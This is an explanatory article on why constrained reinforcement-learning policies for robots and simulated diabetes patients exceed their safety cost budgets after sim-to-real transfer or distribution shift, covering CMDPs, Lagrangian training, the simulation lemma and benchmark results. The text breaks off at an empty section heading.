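# Why constrained policies exceed their cost budgets under distribution shift and sim-to-real transfer

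## What does it mean for a policy to satisfy a constraint?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, adjusting it so that actions with good results become more likely. Safe reinforcement learning also keeps a tally of unwanted behavior, such as collisions or falls, and looks for the controller that performs best while keeping that tally under a fixed limit. Roboticists usually train the controller in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing and minutes of computing replace hours of practice, and then load it onto a physical robot. The training therefore checks the limit only in the simulator. How much that check establishes depends on how the limit is defined, and the usual definition is weaker than the word "safe" suggests.

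### A walking robot with a speed limit on its joints

Suppose a two-legged robot has to walk at whatever speed its operator commands, without turning any joint too fast. At each short time step, the robot is in a *state*, $s$, which contains the information relevant to what happens next. For a biped named Bolt, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists the commanded speed, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, and the previous action. An *action*, $a$, is a set of six target joint angles. The *dynamics*, $p$, give the probability of each next state for every state and action, so they depend on the robot's mass, the length of its legs and the grip of the floor. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the controller, a neural network that turns states into actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting pose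 until the robot falls or reaches a time limit.

A *reward*, $r$, scores each step by how closely the robot's speed matches the command, and its sum over an episode is the *return*. A *cost*, $c$, scores the same step for safety. In the simplest version, it is 1 when any joint exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise. Engineers often set that limit well below what the hardware can tolerate. For a four-legged Unitree Go1, *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) sets the cost to 1 when any joint passes 75% of its permitted angle, so a "violation" on that robot means a joint has come too close to its permitted angle, not that the robot has been damaged.

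One could drop the separate cost and subtract a penalty from the reward instead. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a humanoid learning to squat, and a well-chosen penalty weight gave about the same safety and performance as their constrained method. But the right weight varied widely between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. A limit on joint speed, by contrast, has a physical meaning, and software can even read such limits from the robot's description file (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*).

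The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_p(\pi)\le d$$

$$J_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the *budget*, the highest expected cost the policy may incur. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over starting states, any randomness in the policy, and the dynamics $p$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

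*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) trains a simulated walker with a limit on joint speed. The paper compares the average cost per step over a 1,000-step episode with a budget of 0.1. If each step over the speed limit costs 1, that budget allows 100 such steps per episode.

Whether a policy satisfies its constraint can depend on the discount factor. Mankowitz and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.99$, so a cost at step 500 carries a weight of about 0.007. Speeding in the second half of an episode therefore barely counts toward a discounted budget, while an average over the episode weights every step equally. Other work sums the undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps, so a "cost of 10" may mean different things in different papers.

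### How Lagrangian training enforces the budget

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the constraint into a penalty after all, and let the training process find the weight. That weight is the *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_p(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C_p(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training goes round a loop. The algorithm runs the current policy in the training environment and estimates both its return and its cost. It usually relies for this on a *critic*, a learned estimate of the reward or cost still to come from a given state, with one critic for each. Next it changes the policy a little in the direction that raises $J_p-\lambda C_p$. Then it adjusts the multiplier:

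$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C_p(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the walker's average cost is 0.15 against a budget of 0.1, and $\eta$ is 10. The multiplier goes up by 0.5, and in the next round fast joints weigh more heavily against good walking. If the cost then falls to 0.08, the multiplier comes down by 0.2.

Once the policy's cost is well within its budget, this rule drives $\lambda$ toward zero. Mankowitz and colleagues saw this with their ordinary constrained agents on the walker, where the multiplier quickly reached zero in the unperturbed (*nominal*) environment. When $\lambda$ is zero, the objective is reward alone, and training does not push the cost down until the estimated cost exceeds the budget again.

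According to Kim and colleagues, Lagrangian methods mostly meet the budget by the time the policy settles, but they are sensitive to settings such as the multiplier's starting value and often train unstably. Exceeding the budget during training does little harm in a simulator. The main alternative is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). CPO confines each update to a *trust region*, a small neighborhood of the current policy within which the algorithm can bound how far the new policy will exceed the budget.

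### An average over episodes

When a paper reports that a policy satisfied its constraint, it normally means that an estimate of $C_p(\pi)$ was at or below $d$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constraint applies to expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that every run stays under $d$.

Two versions of the walker could both meet the budget exactly, with an average cost of 0.1 per step, yet an engineer would treat them very differently. One turns its joints too fast for 100 steps in every episode. The other stays within the speed limit in nine episodes out of ten and exceeds it at every step of the tenth.

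They also look different in a test. Researchers can average over only a few episodes, and on hardware very few. For example, As and colleagues ran five trials on a model race car and ten on the Go1. With ten trials, the erratic walker has about a 35% chance of showing no bad episodes, and therefore a measured cost of zero.

Stricter requirements exist. One can bound the chance that anything goes wrong during an episode:

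$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{every state in the episode is safe}\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Mestres and colleagues stress that this requirement is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost, although a small enough budget implies it. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode keeps the chance of any violation at or below 5%. That budget is two thousand times tighter than the walker's allowance of 100 steps. Meeting the 5% requirement does not guarantee meeting the budget, however. A robot that speeds in 4% of its episodes, for 50 steps each time, meets the requirement but averages 2 unsafe steps per episode, which is forty times the budget.

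Staying safe for a whole episode is easy to confuse with being safe at most time steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the whole-episode requirement with one on the probability of being safe, averaged over time steps, and notes that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A robot with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step is safe 99% of the time, but over 1,000 steps it will almost certainly violate its limit at least once.

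*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats even stricter constraints, which must hold with probability 1, either on the total cost of each episode or on the cost at every time step. Expected cost remains the usual choice, partly because it is easier to learn from. Mestres and colleagues found that training directly on whether a whole episode had been safe tended to stall, possibly because that signal is sparse, and they went back to a cost at each step.

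The phrase "with high probability" is also easy to misread. In the safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues, it refers to randomness in the learning process. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm chooses has an expected cost within budget, but a single run of any of those policies can still go over budget.

### Overshoot and violation rate

*Overshoot* is the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, counted as zero when the policy meets it:

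$$\text{overshoot}=\max\big(0,\;C_p(\pi)-d\big).$$

Mankowitz and colleagues use this measure. With a budget of 0.1, a walker with an average cost of 0.15 has an overshoot of 0.05, and one at 0.02 has none. Overshoot is never negative, so a good result in one environment cannot cancel a bad one in another. If the walker's cost is 0.02 on a firm floor and 0.18 on a slippery one, its mean cost is 0.1, which is on budget, but its mean overshoot is 0.04.

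Mestres and colleagues use *violation rate* to mean the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. Others use a similar name for a share of time. *CaT* (2024) reports the proportion of time during which any joint of a real four-legged robot exceeded its torque limit as the robot climbed stairs and platforms. The two figures can differ widely. The steady walker above has a violation rate of 100% by episode and 10% by time, while the erratic one has a rate of 10% by both. Neither rate measures how far past the limit the joint went, and neither does the overshoot when the cost is 0 or 1.

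### One environment

The cost $C_p(\pi)$ depends on both the policy $\pi$ and the environment's dynamics $p$. Training drives $C_p(\pi)$ below $d$ under the simulator's dynamics $p$, but this does not bound $C_{p'}(\pi)$ under other dynamics $p'$. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks. They trained a policy to meet its budget on average in each nominal environment, froze it, and varied a physical parameter. As the parameter moved away from its nominal value, return fell and cost exceeded the budget by more. One response is to require the policy to meet the budget under the worst dynamics in some set, which is a harder problem than the CMDP above.

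*Distribution shift*, the difference between training and deployment, can arise at several points. The most studied kind is a change in the dynamics, such as a different mass, friction, motor strength or limb length. In the main comparison by Mankowitz and colleagues, the nominal walker has a thigh length of 0.225, and the versions used only for testing have thighs as short as 0.148, about a third shorter.

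The motors may carry out the policy's commands inaccurately or late, or something may push the robot. Mathematically, one can include all of these effects in $p$, since the same command now leads to a different next state. In practice, they are a separate matter from changes to the robot's body, because a push comes and goes within an episode while a property such as thigh length stays fixed.

Observation errors can cause a policy to violate a constraint even when the physics is unchanged. If a sensor reads joint speed 10% too low, the policy can hold the measured speed just under the limit while the true speed, which determines the cost, is over it. Observation errors also affect the choice of constraint. On the Go1, As and colleagues limited joint angle because the robot measures it accurately, without filtering or indirect estimation.

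Finally, the hazards can move or look different. This is hardly an issue for the walker unless someone puts obstacles in its way, because its speed limit doesn't depend on its surroundings. It is an immediate issue for the small drone that Mestres and colleagues trained to fly between targets in an arena with a random number of obstacles, some drifting and some heading for the drone. For a policy that works from camera images, even a new color on a familiar obstacle may be a significant change.

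A move from simulator to robot usually involves several of these at once, so Mestres and colleagues randomized many conditions together. For the humanoid, they varied pushes to the body, floor friction, and errors in the estimated center of mass and in the joint sensors. For the drone, they varied thrust, drag and command delays, among other things. Formal treatments tend to be narrower. For example, As and colleagues define the real environment as having the same states, actions, reward, cost and starting conditions as the simulator, but different dynamics. A guarantee based on this definition does not cover sensor error or a moved obstacle unless the designer has built these into the state.

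### Zero-shot transfer and adaptation

In *zero-shot* transfer, the policy runs unchanged in the new environment. For this setting, As and colleagues require the policy to satisfy $C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le d$, where $p^\star$ is the unknown dynamics of the real system, without any training on that system. *Adaptation* updates the policy, or a model behind it, with data from the new environment. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues refines its model of the dynamics from episode to episode, and they require every policy it uses, including the first, to satisfy the constraint. To do so, they must assume some prior knowledge of the dynamics and at least one policy already known to be safe. In either case, an engineer can add a *shield*, a run-time check that blocks or down-weights actions it predicts to be unsafe.

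The boundary between the two is less clear in practice. The method of As and colleagues has a setting that controls how pessimistic the training is. To choose it, they recommend starting on the real robot with the most cautious policy and trying less cautious ones until the measured cost comes close to the budget. No policy learns from the robot, and the first deployment is fully zero-shot, but the later ones depend partly on measurements from the robot.

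## Why does a policy that met its budget in training exceed it elsewhere?

When a trained policy runs unchanged under new dynamics, its expected cost can rise or fall. A rise breaks the constraint if it is larger than the gap between the policy's cost in training and the budget, and constrained training tends to leave only a small gap. Training also favors policies whose cost the simulator underestimates, which makes a rise more likely than a fall.

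### The best policy spends the whole budget

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a constrained problem *tempting* if some policy earns a higher return than the best policy that meets the budget. Any such policy must exceed the budget, because every policy within the budget earns less. If a problem is not tempting, there is little need for safe reinforcement learning, because an engineer could ignore the cost, maximize reward and still meet the budget.

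Their Lemma 2 concerns the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of a tempting problem:

$$C_p(\pi^*)=d.$$

The proof is by contradiction, and the walking robot with a speed limit on its joints can illustrate it. Suppose its best permitted gait costs 0.08 per step against a budget of 0.1, and a faster gait earns more reward but costs 0.28. Before each episode, toss a biased coin that selects the faster gait one time in ten. The average cost is $0.9\times 0.08+0.1\times 0.28=0.1$, exactly on budget, and the average return is higher than before. So the first gait was not the best permitted policy after all. The same trick works for any unspent amount. If $\pi'$ is the tempting policy, the coin should select it with probability

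$$\alpha=\frac{d-C_p(\pi^*)}{C_p(\pi')-C_p(\pi^*)}.$$

A policy that depends only on the current state has no record of the coin toss, so Liu and colleagues prove the lemma for an augmented class of policies, which carry an extra indicator through the episode. They add that most environments don't need the augmentation, because ordinary policies can reach the boundary too. The equality holds only in expectation, so a single episode can still go over budget.

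A policy's *slack* is the unused part of its budget, $d-C_p(\pi)$. If new dynamics raise the expected cost by $\Delta$, the policy exceeds its budget by $\max(0,\Delta-\text{slack})$. With zero slack, any increase in expected cost is a violation. Liu and colleagues conclude the same about small errors in what the policy observes.

Real training only approximates the optimum, so a trained policy may end up slightly above or below the budget. In some problems, exceeding the budget would not earn the policy more reward. The walker of Mankowitz and colleagues, whose multiplier fell to zero, may be one of them. A policy for such a problem can have slack, which a shift must use up before it causes a violation. An engineer can put any problem in this group by setting the budget high enough, but benchmark designers tend to set budgets that bind. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real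 Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, chose the cost limit in each of their three test environments for this purpose. Results from such benchmarks describe policies with little slack, and may overstate the problem for a robot with a generous limit.

### Small errors in the dynamics accumulate

The *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002, gives $\Delta$ exactly. Let $p$ be the simulator's dynamics and $p'$ the real dynamics, with the same costs and starting states in both. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost that the policy incurs from state $s$ onward under the real dynamics.

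Imagine a hybrid run in which the first $k$ transitions come from the simulator and all later ones from the real system, and let $W_k$ be its expected cost. Then $W_0$ is the real cost $C_{p'}(\pi)$, and as $k$ grows, $W_k$ approaches the simulated cost $C_p(\pi)$. The runs for $k$ and $k+1$ differ in the source of a single transition, so

$$W_k-W_{k+1}=\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\big[\delta(s_k,a_k)\big],$$

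$$\delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p'(\cdot|s,a)}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}V(s').$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the future cost that the simulator misses by getting one transition wrong. Add these equations for every $k$, and all the intermediate $W$ terms cancel:

$$C_{p'}(\pi)-C_p(\pi)=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\big[\delta(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

Because of this cancellation, As and colleagues call the result the telescoping lemma.

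A bound follows in two steps. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the *total variation* distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A single wrong transition can then add at most $\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the expected future cost. The weights $\gamma^{k+1}$ sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and so

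$$\big|C_{p'}(\pi)-C_p(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because an error can occur at any step, and the other because each error can affect every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 9.9 cost units. The walker's budget of 0.1 per step comes to about 10 discounted units, so if the simulator is wrong about one transition in a thousand, a policy that just meets the budget in simulation could incur nearly twice that cost on the real robot. Tangri and Calliess add a term for differences in starting states, $\varepsilon_0 c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is only 0.1 at the same error rate because the robot starts once per episode.

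The figure of 9.9 is only an upper limit. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the standard argument overcounts because it adds $\varepsilon$ to the divergence between the simulated and real runs at every step, even after they have fully diverged. Their corrected bound gives about 9.0 for the same numbers. They also construct a two-state example that attains the corrected bound, which proves that no smaller bound holds in general.

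Their example can be adapted to cost with a robot that never falls in simulation but has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step on the real floor. If it cannot get up, and lying there costs 1 per step, its expected cost is 0 in the simulator and about 9.0 in reality. If it gets up after one step, the real cost is only about 0.1, although the simulator is wrong about the same transition by the same probability. The harm from a small error depends mostly on whether the robot can recover from it.

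Total variation is also an awkward measure for a physics simulator. If the simulator puts a foot down at exactly 10.0 cm and the real foot lands at exactly 10.1 cm, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 is therefore a much stricter requirement than it sounds. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when a learned model's predictions go astray over long runs, the likely cause is a one-step error that was already too large by the theory's standard, rather than an accumulation of small errors.

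As and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using the *Wasserstein* distance $D_W$, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so that a millimeter's error counts as a millimeter. For a single simulator, their bound is

$$C_{p'}(\pi)\le C_p(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W\big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. The *Lipschitz constant* $L_C$ is the most that $V$ can change per unit of distance between two states. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) reaches a bound of similar form for a policy that works from an estimate of the real dynamics. The deployed cost is at most the budget plus a Lipschitz constant times the expected error in that estimate.

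One response is to train against a tighter budget than the real one. Tangri and Calliess show that the slack left on the real system is at least the margin between the two budgets minus the simulation-lemma bound, apart from a small correction for finite episodes. For the walker, a guarantee would require reserving 9.9 of the budget of 10 for a possible increase. That leaves 0.1 discounted units for the simulator, or roughly one fast step in a 1,000-step episode. A smaller margin may well be enough in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

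### Training favors policies whose cost the simulator understates

The lemma averages $\delta$ over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, so errors elsewhere do no harm. But training also determines which ones the policy visits, and it can lead the policy to those where the errors are large.

Suppose the walker could use any of ten gaits, each with a true cost of 0.11 per step, just over the budget of 0.1. The simulator estimates five of them at 0.09 and five at 0.13, so its errors average zero. But only the gaits estimated at 0.09 meet the budget in simulation, so any gait chosen in training is one whose cost the simulator underestimates.

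Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the corresponding effect on return, which they call *simulation optimization bias*. An optimizer that picks the policy with the highest simulated return tends to pick one whose return the simulator overestimates. They show that the bias is optimistic even when the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased, and that averaging over more randomly drawn simulators reduces it. Their proof covers only return, but the gait example suggests that training to meet a budget favors policies whose cost the simulator underestimates in much the same way.

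Averaging helps less if every simulator errs in the same direction, as a small example from As and colleagues illustrates. The policy starts in a state where it chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, then moves to either $s_1$ or $s_2$ and stays there forever. It receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step in $s_1$, and neither in $s_2$. In every simulator, $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and $a_2$ does so with probability $\tfrac12$. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. The budget is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\frac12+\varepsilon)$, or 5.4 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

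| Action | Chance of reaching $s_1$, simulated | Cost, simulated | Chance of reaching $s_1$, real | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

In simulation, $a_1$ has the higher reward and its cost exactly meets the budget, so training always selects it. On the real system its cost is 6.3, which is 0.9 over budget, even though every simulator is within 0.1 of reality. Only $a_2$ stays within budget there. Sampling more simulators doesn't help, because none of them includes the higher risk. As and colleagues prove that this happens for any $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter, although the overshoot shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and is 0.09 at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

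The general bound above allows an increase of 9 here, ten times the actual increase of 0.9. The simulators' only error is in the first transition, and a bound that averages $\varepsilon$ over the states visited, like Tangri and Calliess's, gives exactly 0.9.

Strictly speaking, this example shows a shared error combined with a fully used budget. The simulators understate the cost of both actions by the same 0.9, so training can't favor the action whose cost is more understated. Suppose instead that the simulators are right about $a_2$, so its true cost is 4.5. Training still selects $a_1$, which is now the only action with an understated cost, whereas with an accurate simulator the policy could have chosen $a_1$ at most half the time. More generally, As and colleagues warn that a policy may often visit regions where the simulator understates the cost. They propose adding a penalty to the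 cost where randomized simulators disagree.

Underestimating costs can lead to violations even when the environment doesn't change. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compares the cost critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes, and finds that reducing the critic's underestimation leads to fewer violations. Adding a fixed constant to the cost estimate in the paper's method was not a reliable correction, since a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3. A policy can therefore reach deployment with costs underestimated by both the critic and the simulator. Evaluating the finished policy in the simulator exposes only the critic's error.

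### Nothing corrects the policy after training

During training, the multiplier pushes the cost back down whenever it exceeds the budget. A frozen policy on a robot gets no such correction. If the walker's real cost is 0.15 per step, it exceeds its budget by an average of 50 steps in every 1,000-step episode. Continuing to compute the multiplier on the robot would not help, because it is not an input to the policy and acts only by changing the network's weights during training.

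The policy still reacts to what it observes and can recover from a stumble, but its observations usually don't include a running total of cost. The biped Bolt's observations, for example, include no count of past violations. Such a policy behaves the same way in a given state whether it has used none of its budget or all of it.

Continuing to train a policy in the new environment restores the correction for exceeding the budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with policies trained under mismatched dynamics and continues training them under the true dynamics. On real hardware, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the initial one, and the constraint was met throughout learning.

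Tangri and Calliess instead keep the policy frozen and test it before deployment. They assume that a safe controller is already running on the real system. Their method, Dejavu, reweights that controller's recorded runs by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This gives an upper estimate of the new policy's real cost before it has acted on the real system, and Dejavu deploys the policy only if the estimate is under the limit. A poor simulator therefore increases the amount of data needed without making deployment less safe. The experiments set the permitted chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy at 10%, and Dejavu stayed within it in all three environments, with 20 training runs in each. The guarantee assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a floor that becomes slippery after the test.

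### Costs with a threshold can jump

Many safety costs switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. In one of the environments that Tangri and Calliess use, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah earns reward for forward speed and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 3.21 m/s. In another, a robot incurs a cost of 1 when it enters any of 16 hazard regions.

Suppose the runner's speed is normally distributed across steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and its cost budget is 0.1 per step. The highest reward within that budget comes from averaging about 3.15 m/s, which puts the runner over the speed limit on 10% of steps. If a slightly different floor adds 0.05 m/s to its speed, the reward rises by only 1.6%, but the cost almost quadruples to 0.39 per step.

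A steadier runner exceeds the budget by more because it can run closer to the speed limit in simulation. If its speed has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, it can average about 3.20 m/s and still meet the budget there, but the same extra 0.05 m/s then puts it over the limit on practically every step.

Contact and tipping can produce even sharper jumps, because their consequences last. Two robots may lean at almost the same angle, yet one recovers while the other falls and incurs a cost at every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, their expected future costs could differ by nearly 100 units. If the two states are a millimeter apart, the Lipschitz constant $L_C$ must be close to 100 per millimeter, which makes the Wasserstein bound too loose to be useful. Randomness in the policy or the dynamics makes the change in $V$ more gradual, since $V$ averages over many outcomes. As and colleagues assume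 that $V$ has a finite Lipschitz constant in both the simulated and real environments, but near a tipping point this assumption is of little use unless the constant is reasonably small.

### When a shift lowers the cost

The cost difference in the telescoping lemma can be positive or negative. If the real transitions lead on average to states with lower future cost, the real cost is below the simulated one and the policy stays within budget. This can happen when the floor slows the runner or a hazard is moved away from the robot's usual path. Tangri and Calliess note that the gap between simulator and reality reduces slack only when the simulator underestimates cost. They deliberately built their simulators to do so, so their experiments cover only the case where the real cost is higher. When a simulator overestimates cost, the policy leaves part of its budget unused and usually earns less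 reward than it could.

However, shifts in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel. If the floor slows the first runner by 0.05 m/s instead of speeding it up, the cost falls from 0.1 to about 0.01. In a fleet of these robots, with half on fast floors and half on slow ones, the average speed is the same as in simulation, but the average cost is 0.2, twice the budget.

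## How large are the violations when the environment changes?

Bounds like the simulation lemma are often far above the real increase in cost, so researchers also measure the increase directly. They train a policy under one set of conditions, freeze it and run it under others. Experiments on single simulated robots, simulated diabetes patients and teams of simulated robots have all found large losses of safety. Only the single-robot experiments measure overshoot itself, by comparing the new cost with the budget from training. The others measure related quantities.

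### Longer limbs and heavier poles

Mankowitz and colleagues believed they were the first to study this question. They used the Real-World RL suite, a collection of simulated control tasks with built-in constraints and adjustable physics. Besides the walker, they tested a four-legged robot that must keep its joint angles within a range, and a *cartpole*, a cart that slides back and forth to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The pole must not rotate too fast near the upright position.

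Return fell and overshoot rose on all three machines as the physics changed. To compare algorithms, they then chose six tasks and tested each policy in nine or ten held-out environments per task:

| Machine | Budget per step | Altered parameter | Nominal value | Held-out values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.115 | Joint damping | 0 | 0.0025 to 0.035 |
| Cartpole | 0.115 | Slider damping | 0.001 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
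| Cartpole | 0.115 | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Quadruped | 0.7 | Shin length | 0.25 | 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Walker | 0.1 | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
| Walker | 0.1 | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Across these environments, an ordinary constrained policy had an average return of 673 out of a possible 1,000 and an average overshoot of 0.18. A second policy, trained with a different learning algorithm, had an average return of 599 and an average overshoot of 0.19. Both results are averages over five *seeds*, which are training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

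An overshoot of 0.18 is hard to interpret without the budgets. If every step that breaks the constraint costs 1, the quadruped can exceed its budget of 0.7 by at most 0.3. Even if it did so in every environment, the other five tasks would need an average overshoot of about 0.16 to bring the overall average to 0.18. Their budgets are only 0.1 or 0.115, so their average overshoot was larger than any of their budgets.

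But these changes are drastic. The longest shin is nearly five times its nominal length, the heaviest pole has eight times its nominal mass, and the slider damping, which resists the cart's motion, is at least a thousand times its nominal value. Mankowitz and colleagues note that practitioners commonly pick such test environments by hand, and milder choices would have produced a smaller average. Their figures probably overstate the violations to expect from a policy trained in a reasonably accurate simulator.

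The change to the walker is more moderate, shortening its thigh by at most about a third. The ordinary policy met its budget easily in training but satisfied the constraint poorly on a held-out thigh length. Policies trained for the worst of several thigh lengths met the same budget at that length, so the budget was still achievable with the shorter thigh.

### One training patient, nine new ones

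*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes a similar test on simulated people with diabetes, whose bodies cannot regulate blood glucose properly. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low within hours, and too little leaves it high.

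The policy observes a noisy glucose reading, the insulin and carbohydrates still active in the body, the time of day and the meal schedule, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs food. These traits change the dynamics from one patient to the next, and the policy can detect the change only from how glucose responds.

The simulator covers three treatment settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each setting has separate cohorts of ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy with each of eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on the first patient of each cohort, then tested it unchanged on the other nine. They repeated the training with three seeds.

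They report the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, called *time in range*, and a clinical *risk index*. For a glucose level $G$, the index is

$$r(G)=10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\big]^2,$$

averaged over time. It is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. At 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe low glucose, it is about 18.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk, training patient | Risk, unseen patients | Change |
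|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 | +2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 | +2.8 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | +2.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | +2.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | +1.7 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 | +1.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | −0.4 |

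Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range, and their risk index rose by 1.6 to 2.8. On average, their patients' time outside the safe range rose from 14% to 25%, or about two and a half extra hours a day. CPO and Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lag had similar losses, although they enforce the constraint differently.

PCPO is the exception because it never learned the task. It kept the patient it trained on in range only 37% of the time, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a training failure. Its slightly better result on unseen patients is not evidence that its constraint generalized, because it had not learned safe behavior in training.

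On unseen patients, the seven working algorithms had more low-glucose events, the more dangerous kind, than high-glucose events in all three treatment settings. The most uneven result was TRPO-Lag on type 2 patients without a pump, with rates of 20.8% for low glucose and 0.7% for high. The simulator blocks insulin when the sensor reads below 70 and enforces a minimum gap between doses, so these rates already include some protection from outside the policy.

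### How much of the loss comes from the new patients?

Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven. Kwon and colleagues state that they also measured performance on the training patient over seven days, so episode length cannot explain the difference in performance between the training patient and the new patients. Their conference slides list longer episodes as a second kind of generalization, but the main comparison does not measure that effect because both sides use seven-day episodes.

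The main table makes the size of the loss look more certain than it is. It gives CPO a time in range of 76.7% on unseen patients, but a simple average of the paper's results for the three treatment settings gives 80.0%. A separate test in the same paper, with fully compliant patients, is consistent with the higher figure. Averaging the settings for all seven working algorithms gives losses of about 5 to 11.5 points and increases in risk of about 1.0 to 2.7. Every working algorithm still does worse on unseen patients, but for some the loss may be little more than half of what the main table shows.

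The unseen patients may also be harder to treat. If a policy tuned to one of them managed only 80% time in range on that patient, a drop from 87% to 77% would mostly reflect difficulty. Training a policy on each unseen patient and using its result as the reference would separate difficulty from the effect of the shift. The comparison on the walker's shorter thigh similarly showed that another policy could meet the budget. PCPO's results give no sign that the new patients are harder, but PCPO fails on every patient, so its results are a poor measure of difficulty.

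Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a policy trained on many patients might lose less time in range. Kwon and colleagues chose this setup to represent settings where data from individual patients are scarce. They also tested a shield, which recovered much of the lost time in range for several algorithms.

### Clinical targets and the trained budget

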